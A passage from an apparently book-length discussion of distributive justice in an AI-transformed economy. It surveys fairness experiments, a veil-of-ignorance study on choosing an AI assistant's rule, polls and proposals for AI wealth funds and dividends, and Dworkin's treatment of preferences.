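Researchers have gathered a lot of evidence on attitudes to distribution, but most experiments measure what people think is a fair division. No-envy and undominated diversity depend instead on what people want for their own lives. Cai would give up only 1 unit of money for another level of the trait, but might still want society to compensate Ada and Bela generously, knowing that other people mind poor health more. Bela might mind poor health a great deal and still believe that nobody owes anyone anything for bad luck. With these views, if they were asked in a survey whether the gap should be 6, Cai would say yes and Bela would say no. Using those answers as weights would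 wrongly imply that Cai minds poor health more than Bela does.

### Three ideals of fairness

For *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues recruited 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student started with 300 kroner, about 50 dollars, and could invest it in two games. A random draw decided whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, told them what both had invested and produced, and asked each to propose a division of the total. One proposal, picked at random, set the payments, so a generous proposal could reduce the proposer's own earnings.

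Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while another invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. Strict egalitarians would split the 1,000 kroner evenly. Libertarians would let both keep what they produced. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for how much they invest but not for their rate of return, so they would divide the total in proportion to the investments, giving the first student 667 and the second 333.

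The students also wanted money for themselves. In the researchers' model, a student who keeps *y* out of a total of *X* is trying to maximize

$$\gamma y-\beta\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X},$$

where *m* is the amount the student considers their own fair share, γ is the weight they give to money and β the weight they give to fairness. The best choice is *y* = *m* + γ*X*/β, or the whole total if that is smaller. In the example above, a student who keeps 900 of the 1,000 kroner could be a libertarian who is slightly greedy or an egalitarian who is very greedy. The researchers therefore couldn't classify individuals, but by comparing choices across different pairings they could estimate how common each ideal was in the group.

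They estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. About a third gave fairness so little weight that they most often offered nothing. The students don't represent Norway as a whole, but it is striking that such a small and similar group disagreed so much about such a simple case.

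### Sixty countries

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Across the World*, studied more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which are home to 80% of the world's population according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*. The participants were spectators with no money at stake, and each considered two workers who had done an online task. One worker had earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. The spectator could keep the earnings as they were, reduce the difference or split the money equally.

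Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the more productive worker had won. A third group also learned that a lottery had decided, but half of any money they took from the winner never reached the loser. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports that the spectators left an average Gini index of 0.37 after the lottery with no such loss, 0.68 when productivity decided, and 0.42 after the lottery with the loss. The source of the inequality therefore affected their choices much more than the cost of correcting it.

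In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) showed each spectator only one version, so they could estimate how common each view was in a country but not which view a given person held. Suppose 30% of a country's spectators accept inequality after a lottery and 70% accept it when productivity decides. The researchers would count the 30% who accept inequality even from luck as libertarians, the 30% who equalize even earned pay as egalitarians, and the remaining 40% as meritocrats. They found few meritocrats in China, India and many poorer countries. The United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had many more libertarians and Norway had many more egalitarians.

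This method can misclassify people who don't like to interfere, because someone who leaves the lottery result in place out of reluctance to choose counts as a libertarian. Belguise, Huang and Mo raise this possibility about Chinese respondents in *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?* (2024).

Meritocrats' choices also depend on their beliefs about the facts. *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022) shows that when it is unclear how an inequality arose, meritocrats who ignore a signal about merit can act like egalitarians, while those who overlook how common luck is can act like libertarians. Two meritocrats could therefore disagree about taxing the owners of AI companies because one thinks the owners were brilliant and the other thinks they were lucky. People worldwide believe that luck creates more inequality than merit does.

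Views about fairness seem to matter for policy. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) found large differences in support for taxes and transfers between egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in the United States and five European countries. Future managers may not share the public's views. In *Are elites meritocratic and efficiency-seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and Somerville, 2026), MBA students chose more unequal divisions than the average American.

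### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) turned Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, into an online game. Across five studies, 2,508 participants each harvested trees in a group of four, where some positions were much more productive than others. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants thought these players were human.

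Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant could either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others did not.

In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, not knowing one's position multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the informed participants had chosen that rule, about 70% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In one of these studies, 66% of people who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that rule when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

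The wording may have contributed to the result. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B", keeping only charts of the outcomes, the veil had no significant effect. That study had 235 participants, so it may have missed a small effect. The researchers also told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they tested only one harvesting scenario and that results might vary across cultures.

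A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the players harvested only one good, so everyone could see who was worst off. In the four-person example, at a gap of 4, Bela thinks people with the lower trait level are worse off, and Cai thinks people with the higher level are. They could both vote to help the worst-off and still disagree about whom to help.

### A poll on AI companies' stock

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,690 American adults 17 questions on June 18 and 19. One question, as paraphrased in Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), was whether the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-run investment fund). Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) reports that 69% were in favor,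 and that support was 64% when the pollsters linked the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill to do this.

Random sampling error for a poll of this size is only about 2 percentage points. The wording is a larger source of doubt, and The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists it among the objections to the poll. Half is also a very large share compared with the donated stock in a rival plan, which industry sources quoted in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) put at 1% to 5%. Some people who said yes to half may have meant only that the public should own some share.

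People who agree that a fund should own the shares may disagree about how it should divide the income. One supporter may expect equal dividends, another better hospitals and a third help for people who lose their jobs. The poll provides even less information about the lives these people want to lead, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results on job guarantees and basic income have the same limitation.

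### What people want for themselves

Market choices are better evidence of how much people value a trait because people pay for them. Suppose a treatment that raises the trait by one level costs 2 units of money, and Bela buys it but Ada doesn't. We learn that Bela values the increase at 2 units or more and Ada values it at 2 or less, but not that the exact values are 3 and 1. If Ada had only 1 unit to spend, we couldn't conclude that she values it at 2 or less.

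Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that purchases also reflect impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts work ahead of friends leaves the same record of choices whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists have tried to filter out distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues argue that somebody must first decide what counts as a distortion, which can't be determined from the purchases.

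Surveys can ask about things nobody sells, such as hearing, but the answers can change greatly with the method, as da Costa and colleagues found in France. Undominated diversity makes this problem worse because it depends on the smallest amount anyone would accept as compensation for a disadvantage. Suppose 2,000 people say how much money would make up for deafness, and 1% of them misread the question. If one of those 20 people enters zero, deaf people lose their claim to compensation. If one person in a million really wouldn't mind being deaf, a survey of this size has a 0.2% chance of including such a person. The lowest answer is then much more likely to be a mistake than to reflect a real conception of the good.

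Public deliberation, in which a group of citizens hears and discusses evidence before answering, can help check such answers. Van Parijs wanted to count only rankings that are informed and available to others. A scholar who wouldn't mind losing mobility could explain why, and the rest of the group could say whether they can imagine living that way. But a group small enough for a real discussion will leave out many ways of life, and some people may change their answers to fit in.

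### AI systems that ask

An AI system could in principle hold that kind of conversation with everyone. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) set out a research program on making language models serve people with different values. It distinguished three kinds of model. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A "steerable" model can answer from whatever perspective the user specifies. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

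Suppose we ask how much money would make up for the lower trait level in the four-person example. An Overton pluralistic model should list both 2 and 6 as reasonable answers. A steerable model should give 6 when we ask it to answer as Bela, and a distributionally pluralistic model should give 2 half the time and 6 half the time. A model trained to please the average person might give 4, which nobody in the example would choose.

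Sorensen and colleagues worried about this sort of averaging, and reported evidence that the standard training methods of the time might make models less representative of the range of human opinion. Losing rare views would matter a great deal for undominated diversity. When Eli, who doesn't mind the trait, joined the four-person society, the required gap fell from 2 to 0. A simulation that left him out would return the gap to 2. Ada might welcome this, but it would result from an error in the data and would give no reason to discount Eli's view.

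By the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues were arguing that neither rankings nor free text represents values well enough. They proposed "thick models of value", which record why people want things and try to separate lasting values from passing impulses. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. Two people with the same diagnosis could then have quite different claims. The proposal offers a way of asking about values more than a set of findings, and Edelman and colleagues describe it as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

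They also point out that choosing which questions to ask, as every method here must, already requires some idea of what values are, because there are infinitely many comparisons we could ask a person to make. To learn whether someone values integrity, for instance, we have to know to ask about telling an unkind truth or keeping a promise that has become hard to keep.

### Cai's false report

Cai has a reason to lie even on a perfect questionnaire. If everyone answers truthfully, the required gap under Van Parijs's theory is 2, so Ada and Bela get 6 units each and Cai and Dora get 4 each. If Cai claims a weight of 0, the required gap falls to 0 and everyone gets 5. Cai gains 1 unit, as does Dora, who told the truth, while Ada and Bela each lose 1.

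In a large society, a single convincing liar is enough, and everyone with the higher trait level gains from the lie. Other ways of setting the gap are less fragile:

| How society sets the gap | Gap if everyone is honest | Gap if Cai claims 0 | Cai's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest answer | 2 | 0 | rises from 4 to 5 |
| Average answer | 4 | 3.5 | rises from 3 to 3.25 |
| Midpoint of the two middle answers | 4 | 4 | stays at 3 |

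Using the middle answers stops Cai from gaining by lying only because Cai's honest answer was already low. If Dora is the one who claims 0, the gap falls to 2 and Dora's share rises from 3 to 4. In a big population, one lie hardly changes the middle answer, but if most people have the higher trait level and they all claim 0, the middle answer is 0.

A rule that uses a standard trait can shift the temptation to misreport to someone else. With a standard of 3, Cai's answer doesn't affect anyone's money, but Ada can get a share of 8 instead of 5 by claiming to mind the trait as much as Bela does.

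Purchases are harder to fake because people have to live with what they buy, but faking can still benefit a buyer in a small market. In Dworkin's auction, the first Eli valued computing time twice as much as farmland and spent 12 tokens on 12 units of it. Suppose he pretends that a unit of computing is worth only 0.6 units of land to him. The auctioneer then has to lower the price of computing to 0.75 and raise the price of land to 1.25. Eli can now afford all the computing and 2.4 units of land. By his true values, this bundle is worth 26.4 instead of 24. Fay can afford only 9.6 units of land instead of 12. With millions of bidders, Eli's behavior would hardly affect prices, so he would gain almost nothing by pretending.

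That protection disappears if the treasury uses purchases to set compensation. Suppose Cai can buy another level of the trait for 0.6 units of money. That level is worth 1 to Cai, so Cai loses 0.4 by turning it down. But if the refusal convinces the treasury that Cai doesn't care about the trait, Cai gains 1.

Experiments give some evidence that people report their values honestly. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that high stakes did not significantly change measured views of fairness. In *What is fair?*, a large American experiment, people gave up substantial sums to put their preferred principle into practice. If the Norwegian students had adopted whichever ideal favored them in each pairing, they could have justified keeping 59% of the money on average instead of 50%. They actually kept 73% when the ideals could imply different splits and 71% when all three implied an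 equal split, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the students could keep the money without an excuse, whereas Cai can gain only by lying.

The best protection against false answers is to ask people before they know which answer will benefit them. Behind the veil in the insurance example, Cai would buy 1 unit of cover, which guarantees a sum of 7. If Cai falsely claimed not to care and got no cover, Cai would face an even chance of 6 or 8, which is worse for someone who dislikes risk.

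This also works when everyone must have the same policy, provided society uses the middle answer. If we count the Eli who doesn't mind the trait, the five people would want 0, 1, 1, 3 and 3 units of cover, so the policy would provide 1. Bela wants more but can't get it by asking for 10, and asking for less than 1 could only make things worse. If society used the average instead, Bela could get more cover by exaggerating.

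Weidinger and colleagues could use a real veil of ignorance because they controlled who learned what. Governments mostly deal with adults who already know their health, but could still ask them about future risks, such as dementia, or survey people before a genetic test becomes available.

An AI system that had read years of Cai's messages might be harder to fool than a questionnaire, but it matters who controls it. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system perfectly aligned with its operator's intentions can still lead to bad outcomes for society. An assistant that served only Cai's interests would help Cai claim a weight of 0. A system that reported to the treasury would need access to private messages, which few people would want to give it.

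### Fitting the evidence to the tests

Goods dominance requires only a list of goods and a measure of how much of each people have, not evidence about their values. Experiments on fairness can't fill its gaps, because we can know that someone is a meritocrat without knowing how much money they would give up for better health.

To check for no-envy, we need to know whether each person would trade places with each of the others. For four people, that takes 12 answers, which we could collect in interviews. But in the four-person example, honest answers would only confirm that every division leaves someone envious.

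Under undominated diversity, one credible person who wouldn't mind a disadvantage is enough to cancel compensation for it, whereas no sample can prove that everybody would mind. The test is more practical if compensation is canceled only when at least 1% of people wouldn't mind. A survey of 10,000 people should include about 100 from a group of that size, enough to study their reasons and look for mistakes. The test would still be vulnerable to organized lying.

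Dworkin's insurance scheme can draw on experiments in which people choose cover before learning their luck, but choices about small sums of money may be a poor guide to how people would insure against blindness. A rule based on a standard preference can use surveys to estimate the typical weight, and a rule based on a standard trait can use them to estimate what each person would pay for better health. But we can't learn from surveys whether the typical preference should be the standard for people who don't share it, or which trait level should be the standard.

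The studies of fairness are most useful once a test has allowed several divisions. If every gap from 2 to 6 is acceptable, a legislature could reasonably ask which one citizens think is fair. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians may still give different answers, and a country with many libertarians may reject compensation altogether. Those voters would be rejecting the aim of the test, and better information about what Ada and Bela want would not change their minds.

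## AI dividends, services, funds and capital grants, 2019–2026

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains begin with how to collect the money. They contain less detail on the form in which people should receive it, although the form matters more to people who want different things from life.

### A promise made before the money exists

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. By this they meant profits that a company could earn only after a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The promise would work like an income tax with rising rates, except that the brackets depend on a company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

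| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion of that slice the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes a profit of 5 trillion dollars in 2060, when gross world product is 268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first 268 billion, 1% of the next 2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining 2.32 trillion. In total it owes 488 billion dollars, a little under a tenth of its profit.

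A company that signs a promise early gives up little, because it will probably never owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a tax might be better overall, but a promise needs only the companies' consent, not a political majority, and the money can cross borders.

They left open who should get it. They wanted the distributors to be effective, accountable, trusted by the public, and acceptable enough to AI developers that the developers would sign. Their spending examples include retraining, pay for community service, and dividends to protect people who could no longer find work. Someone who wants to stay useful might choose community service, while someone glad to stop working would choose the dividend. Because the developers have to be satisfied, they also have some influence over which of these preferences is met.

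### A claim for everyone

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) claims that everyone in the world has a moral right to benefit materially from advanced technology. It introduces this claim with two cases. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, Volvo let every carmaker use its new seat belt for free.

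They offer five arguments. People have human rights to essentials that technology can supply. Technology creates an opportunity to do a great deal of good. It is unfair for a person's prospects to depend so much on where they were born. Inventors draw on knowledge that people around the world have built up. And the rules of the global economy have helped cause the inequality that exists when new technologies arrive.

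These arguments justify sharing different amounts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh worry that the first has a cap, since a claim based on unmet needs ends once those needs are met. A claim based on shared knowledge has no obvious cap. Two people could therefore agree that everyone should benefit from AI while one wants to guarantee food and medicine and the other wants equal shares of the profits.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect a mixture of open research, free access, public services and international action to deliver the benefit, but they don't settle on a method. They insist that people should actually benefit, not merely have the opportunity. This is a demanding standard for free AI services, because parents who refuse an AI tutor for religious reasons have had the opportunity but gained nothing from it.

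### Shares in the AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create an American AI wealth fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above 200 million dollars would pay a one-time tax of half their stock. The president would choose the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate approval, and the fund could never sell the shares. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of their average market value on public dividends and needs such as education, health care and housing. Sanders expected the first dividends to be about 1,000 dollars per person.

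The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced the senator's bill in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Five percent of the fund would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. A $1,000 dividend would use nearly all of that allowance, so any money for hospitals or housing would have to come out of the dividend. The bill leaves Congress to choose between cash and services.

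The fund might also receive too little money. Since it can't sell shares, it depends on the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. Even a profitable company may be unable to pay enough. If its market value is 40 times its annual profit, paying out all its profit would yield only 2.5% of that value a year.

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that President Trump prefers voluntary stakes. OpenAI has offered the government 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to American Companies' *OpenAI Proposes 5% Stake for Federal AI Fund*. That is about $125 per American, which would yield around $6 a year at a 5% return. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and says that shares from OpenAI and other companies could go into Trump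 accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Vice President Vance has said that Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The term means spreading ownership widely at the start, so that less redistribution is needed later.

According to Roll Call, Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Trump's fund was still only an idea in late August, when Zuckerman (2026) warned in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that it might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

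Sanders wants the public to use its shareholder votes to block developments that would hurt people, such as large job losses. But shareholders also gain when a company grows. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Financial Express, fears that a government with a stake would care more about its investment than about protecting the public. The same worry applies to Sanders's fund, because people who voted to slow automation would be voting to cut their own dividends along with everyone else's.

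According to Zuckerman, Sanders justifies the fund by saying that Americans deserve a share because AI companies built their systems from the work of the nation's creators. Creators in other countries, whom the fund does not cover, contributed too, so the same argument would give them a claim, much as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from shared knowledge does.

### Scoring the alternatives

Economists have begun to compare these proposals. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's new institute, evaluates eleven policies under four headings: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across economic scenarios.

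Scoring policies under four headings raises Rawls's indexing problem again. Eleven policies make 55 pairs. If the four scores were independent and never tied, one policy would beat the other under every heading in about an eighth of the pairs, or roughly seven. Ranking the policies in the other 48 or so pairs would require weighting the headings, and people who want different things will weigh agency against welfare differently.

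*Economic Policy for AGI*, a research paper from Google DeepMind, covers 24 policies in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy almost without work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people with incomes below a set level a fraction of the shortfall. If the level is 24,000 and the fraction is half, someone with no income gets 12,000 and someone earning 10,000 gets 7,000. A basic income of 12,000 with a 50% tax on all earnings would leave them with the same totals, 12,000 and 17,000.

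Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, likewise see value in policies that hold up in several scenarios. This is sensible when nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, but it doesn't address disagreement about the good. A negative income tax protects a welder's income whether AI replaces a few jobs or most of them, but either way it doesn't satisfy a welder who wants a job.

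### Who controls the capital?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposals by what people would receive. A universal basic income gives them cash. Universal basic services give them free access to necessities such as health care, housing and food. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and distributes the income from it. Universal basic capital gives each person their own assets, such as shares in AI companies or an index fund, perhaps with limits on selling them.

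Trammell and Ho think the main disagreement is about how much control people get over the capital that produces the income. Cash gives them very little, because they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A fund adds the powers of a shareholder, and it can collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. People who own capital personally can use those powers and collect dividends without relying on the state. At one extreme, Trammell and Ho imagine machines that each citizen could shut down or even destroy, much as workers can withdraw their labor in a strike. At the other, people depend on the continued generosity of robot owners. The Windfall Clause would belong near the second extreme, although a signed promise is safer than generosity. The scale doesn't cover free services, which concern what people consume.

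Trammell and Ho point out that control has more than one dimension. Suppose the public holds half of a company's shares, 60% of citizens want to stop a project, and all the private shareholders want to continue. If a fund casts all the public's votes as the majority of citizens wish, the vote ties and a motion to continue fails. If citizens hold the shares and vote separately, the motion gets 70% of the votes. The fund thus gives the majority of citizens more power, and the other 40% less, than personal shares do. Both offer more control than cash, but neither clearly offers more than the other, so even a ranking by control is only a partial ordering.

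The case for giving people control rests on the fear that if robots do the work, the state may have less reason to keep paying people who contribute nothing. Democracy and the welfare state developed when the rich needed workers, who could organize and strike. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support many people whose labor earns little, especially the old. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most voters expect to be old one day, but few owners of robots would expect to lose them all.

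### Reasons to give something other than cash

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state should buy shares on people's behalf, even though people with enough cash could buy them themselves if they wanted to.

People may save too little or invest badly, partly because they are used to living off their work and trusting the state. Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owners, because a few very rich people with armies of autonomous drones would be a danger to everybody. The state may be able to do some things more cheaply. For example, a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't.

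The argument that people save poorly is the hardest to reconcile with neutrality. Some people save little by mistake, but others would rather spend what they have on their friends this year. An official who forces both to hold shares treats the second choice as a mistake too. The other two reasons concern danger to other people and cost, so they don't require judging how someone chooses to live. People may still disagree about how much cash the extra protection is worth.

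### Which lives each form suits

Suppose a government can give each adult 10,000 a year in cash, services that cost the same amount, or shares worth 200,000 that pay 5% a year.

Cash payments suit people who want things money can buy, including those who mainly want time for prayer or for looking after a parent. They are less useful to a 25-year-old who needs 80,000 now to open a bakery. A bank might lend against the future payments, but Trammell and Ho mention that governments might forbid this, as the United States does for social security, to stop people from impoverishing themselves.

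People with large needs benefit most from services. Someone with a serious illness may receive treatment worth 60,000 in a year when a healthy neighbor uses almost nothing. Most ways of life are also compatible with using medicine and clean water, so services that meet basic needs do little to favor one conception of the good over another. For poor countries, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that providing technology can work better than sending money, which often comes with conditions. They cite mobile phones, which have helped people there earn a living and get health information.

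Free AI services are more divisive. A family that thinks children should learn only from people gains almost nothing from an AI tutor, and a patient who wants a human doctor gains little from automated diagnosis. They may end up worse off if the government closes the human-staffed school or clinic.

Whether a public fund suits someone depends on how it spends its income. Alaska's fund pays out cash, while Norway's supports public services. Zuckerman puts Norway's fund at more than $390,000 per citizen, so a large enough fund can matter a great deal. Some people would also value the fund itself because they want society to own its machines together, but many others would care only about what they get from it.

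Personal capital suits people who value security or control. Someone who distrusts the government can keep the shares, a parent can leave them to a child, and the baker can sell some of them if the law allows. But dividends fall when companies do badly, so someone who dislikes risk may prefer a steady payment. Someone who objects to AI may not want to own part of an AI company, and would need at least the right to exchange the shares for something else.

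### Comparing packages

In its simplest version, each of these forms offers everyone the same thing. Equal cash or equal shares would therefore leave Ada with the same complaint against Cai as the equal split did. An heir to an AI fortune also receives an equal dividend, so only the tax that pays for it narrows the gap between the heir and everyone else. Trammell and Ho set aside how the state raises the money, but undominated diversity applies to everything a person has, so the tax matters as much as the benefit.

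Suppose two people have the same traits and savings, but one gets a service and some cash, while the other gets no service but *d* more in cash. As with a missing trait, the comparison between them is undecided when *d* lies between the smallest and largest amounts that people in the society would accept instead of the service.

Suppose the society has three kinds of people, who value two services differently:

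| Service | Cash they would accept instead, per year | Values of *d* that leave the comparison open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic health care | 3,000, 5,000 or 9,000 | 3,000 to 9,000 |
| AI tutor and adviser | 0, 2,000 or 6,000 | 0 to 6,000 |

If the government provides health care everywhere except in one remote region, everyone agrees that the residents have a worse package, and they should receive at least 3,000 each. If it instead leaves the region out of the AI service, the residents have no claim, because some people wouldn't want the service even for free. Requiring 1% of the population to disagree before a claim lapses was a fairly good answer to Eli, but it may not help here, because people who want nothing to do with AI could easily make up more than 1% of a country.

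This is a bad result for residents who would have welcomed a free AI tutor. Van Parijs could count the option of using one as part of real freedom, but someone who thinks AI tutors are harmful may not want them offered nearby.

Other differences are easier to judge. If everything else is the same, nearly everyone would prefer 10,000 a year to 8,000, and a payment with a firm legal guarantee to one without. But people would disagree about whether 10,000 a year in cash is better than 200,000 in shares, because some want a steady income and others want something they own. Some may even prefer shares they can't sell, because a legal ban on selling gives them a reason to refuse relatives who ask for money.

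The test also doesn't tell a government which package to give everyone. Suppose the government spends the whole 10,000 per person on AI tutoring that hardly anybody wants. People with the same traits and savings then have identical endowments, so none of them has a complaint against another. To criticize this policy, we have to compare it with an alternative they would all prefer, such as cash.

### Letting people choose

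The government could instead offer everyone a choice between forms of benefit that cost the same. People who reject AI could take cash, and people who distrust the government could take shares. As in Dworkin's auction, nobody would envy a neighbor's choice, because they could have made it themselves. Offering a choice improves on plain cash only when the government includes something that people can't buy, or can't buy as cheaply.

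Choice affects how we should apply undominated diversity. Suppose the four people have 6, 6, 4 and 4 units of money, and the state offers Ada and Bela a treatment that raises the trait from 1 to 2 and costs 2 units:

| Option | Ada's valuation | Bela's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 6 units, stay at level 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Pay 2 units, rise to level 2 | 6 | 10 |

Ada keeps the money and Bela takes the treatment, which makes Bela better off and nobody worse off. But Bela now has 4 units and level 2, while Cai has 4 units and level 3, and everyone prefers Cai's position. If we looked only at what people end up with, Bela's beneficial choice would have created a claim to compensation. It makes more sense to apply the test to the options people had. Bela could have kept 6 units at level 1, which Ada and Cai consider as good as what Cai has.

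Offering benefits in forms of equal cost is difficult because the cost per person of a service often depends on how many people use it. Suppose a service costs 600 to set up and 2 for each user. With 100 users, the total is 800, or 8 each. If the government offers 8 in cash to anyone who declines the service and half of the users take it, the government pays them 400 and still spends 700 on the service, for a total of 1,100. To keep the total at 800, it can refund only the 2 it saves when each person leaves.

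AI services may often be like this, since developing a system costs a lot however few people use it. A person with a religious objection would then get a refund of 2, while each neighbor gets a service that costs 8 on average. Dworkin's answer to people with expensive tastes is weaker here than in the auction, because the government could have spent the money on something other than this service. A refund above 2 would be a reasonable concession if only a few people wanted it.

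Letting people choose between health care and cash can also raise the total bill if they already know how healthy they are. Suppose treatment costs 2 a year for half of a group of 100 people and 14 for the rest, so that the average is again 8. The healthier half will take 8 in cash, and the total bill will rise from 800 to 1,100. As with Dworkin's insurance, free choice works much better when people choose before they know their risks.

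Some benefits also depend on what everyone else chooses. Suppose 100 people can each take 10 in cash or shares worth 9 to them. Each person who holds shares makes it a little harder for a few owners to seize power, which is worth 0.05 to each of the 100. Whatever the others do, a person gains 9.05 by taking the shares and 10 by taking the cash, so everyone takes the cash. If everyone took the shares, each would have 9 + 100 × 0.05 = 14. This is a good argument for making some share ownership compulsory if wide ownership gives that much protection, which is a guess at present. People who think the danger is small would see themselves as giving up cash for nothing.

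Finally, people change their minds. Someone who sells all their shares at 25 to travel may want security at 50, and may have children who never had a say. A choice between cash and services is easy to reverse if it can be made again every year, but selling capital is harder to undo. Letting people sell part of their shares and keep the rest until later would help the baker without exposing the 50-year-old to ruin. This limit would still frustrate people who want to live entirely for the present, and a government that adopts it should admit that it is overruling them.

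### What none of the packages can replace

In a 2026 presentation, the economist Anton Korinek listed the distribution of "meaning & agency" as a concern alongside the distribution of income. The welder who wanted a job probably valued work partly because other people needed it. The government can pay the welder to make things that machines make better, but the welder will know that the work isn't needed. O'Keefe and colleagues' idea of paying for community service is more promising, because neighbors may want a person's company or care even when machines can do everything else. However, it would suit someone who loved welding less well than someone who likes looking after people.

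A person's surroundings are just as hard to replace. Suppose everyone in a fishing village receives a generous dividend, and most of the younger families use it to move to the city. They are better off, but the village school closes and the harbor empties. An old man who wanted to spend his life among those families has the same dividend, but he can't use it to make them want to stay.

Comparing endowments may not reveal either loss. If AI ends paid work for everyone, a painter and a welder with the same health and dividend have identical endowments. Neither has a complaint against the other under no-envy or undominated diversity, even though the painter has all the free time they could want and the welder has lost the life they cared about.

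## Bargains between people who want different futures, 2025–2026

The old man in the fishing village wanted the younger families to stay, so his wish was about their lives as well as his own. Many conceptions of the good include wishes like this. People may want their language to outlive them, or a rainforest they will never visit to survive. Advanced AI could widen the scope of such wishes, because it might let people alive now decide how later generations use distant planets and stars.

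### Why comparing endowments doesn't settle this

Nell wants a river to stay wild, and Omar wants a dam on it. They have the same money, health and talents, and trading places would leave each of them with the same river. Like the painter and the welder, they have no complaint against each other under no-envy or undominated diversity, whether or not the government builds the dam. But either decision will bitterly disappoint one of them.

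The government could try to compensate whoever loses. Dworkin argued against this in the first chapter of *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), where he distinguished three kinds of preference. Personal preferences are about a person's own experiences or situation. Political preferences are about what other people should have. Impersonal preferences are about things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the survival of a species.

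Dworkin imagines Charles, who hopes that no species will ever die out. Charles doesn't especially enjoy looking at animals but thinks the world is worse without them. A useful new dam would wipe out a small fish, the snail darter. To make Charles's hopes as successful as other people's, society would have to give him a vast sum, which he could spend on lobbying against further extinctions. Dworkin denies that equality requires this, because the money would come out of other people's fair shares. Charles should have an equal vote and an equal chance to argue his case, and officials should arguably weigh his disappointment when they decide about the dam.

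Political preferences raise a different problem. Pia and Quinn are competing for one place at a law school, which would be worth 10 to Pia and 8 to Quinn. Five neighbors would each gain 1 from seeing Quinn succeed. If officials add up everyone's gains, Quinn wins by 13 to 10, and Pia loses the place because fewer people like her. Dworkin objected in 1977 that counting such preferences, which he called double counting, makes people's chances depend on how much others like or respect them.

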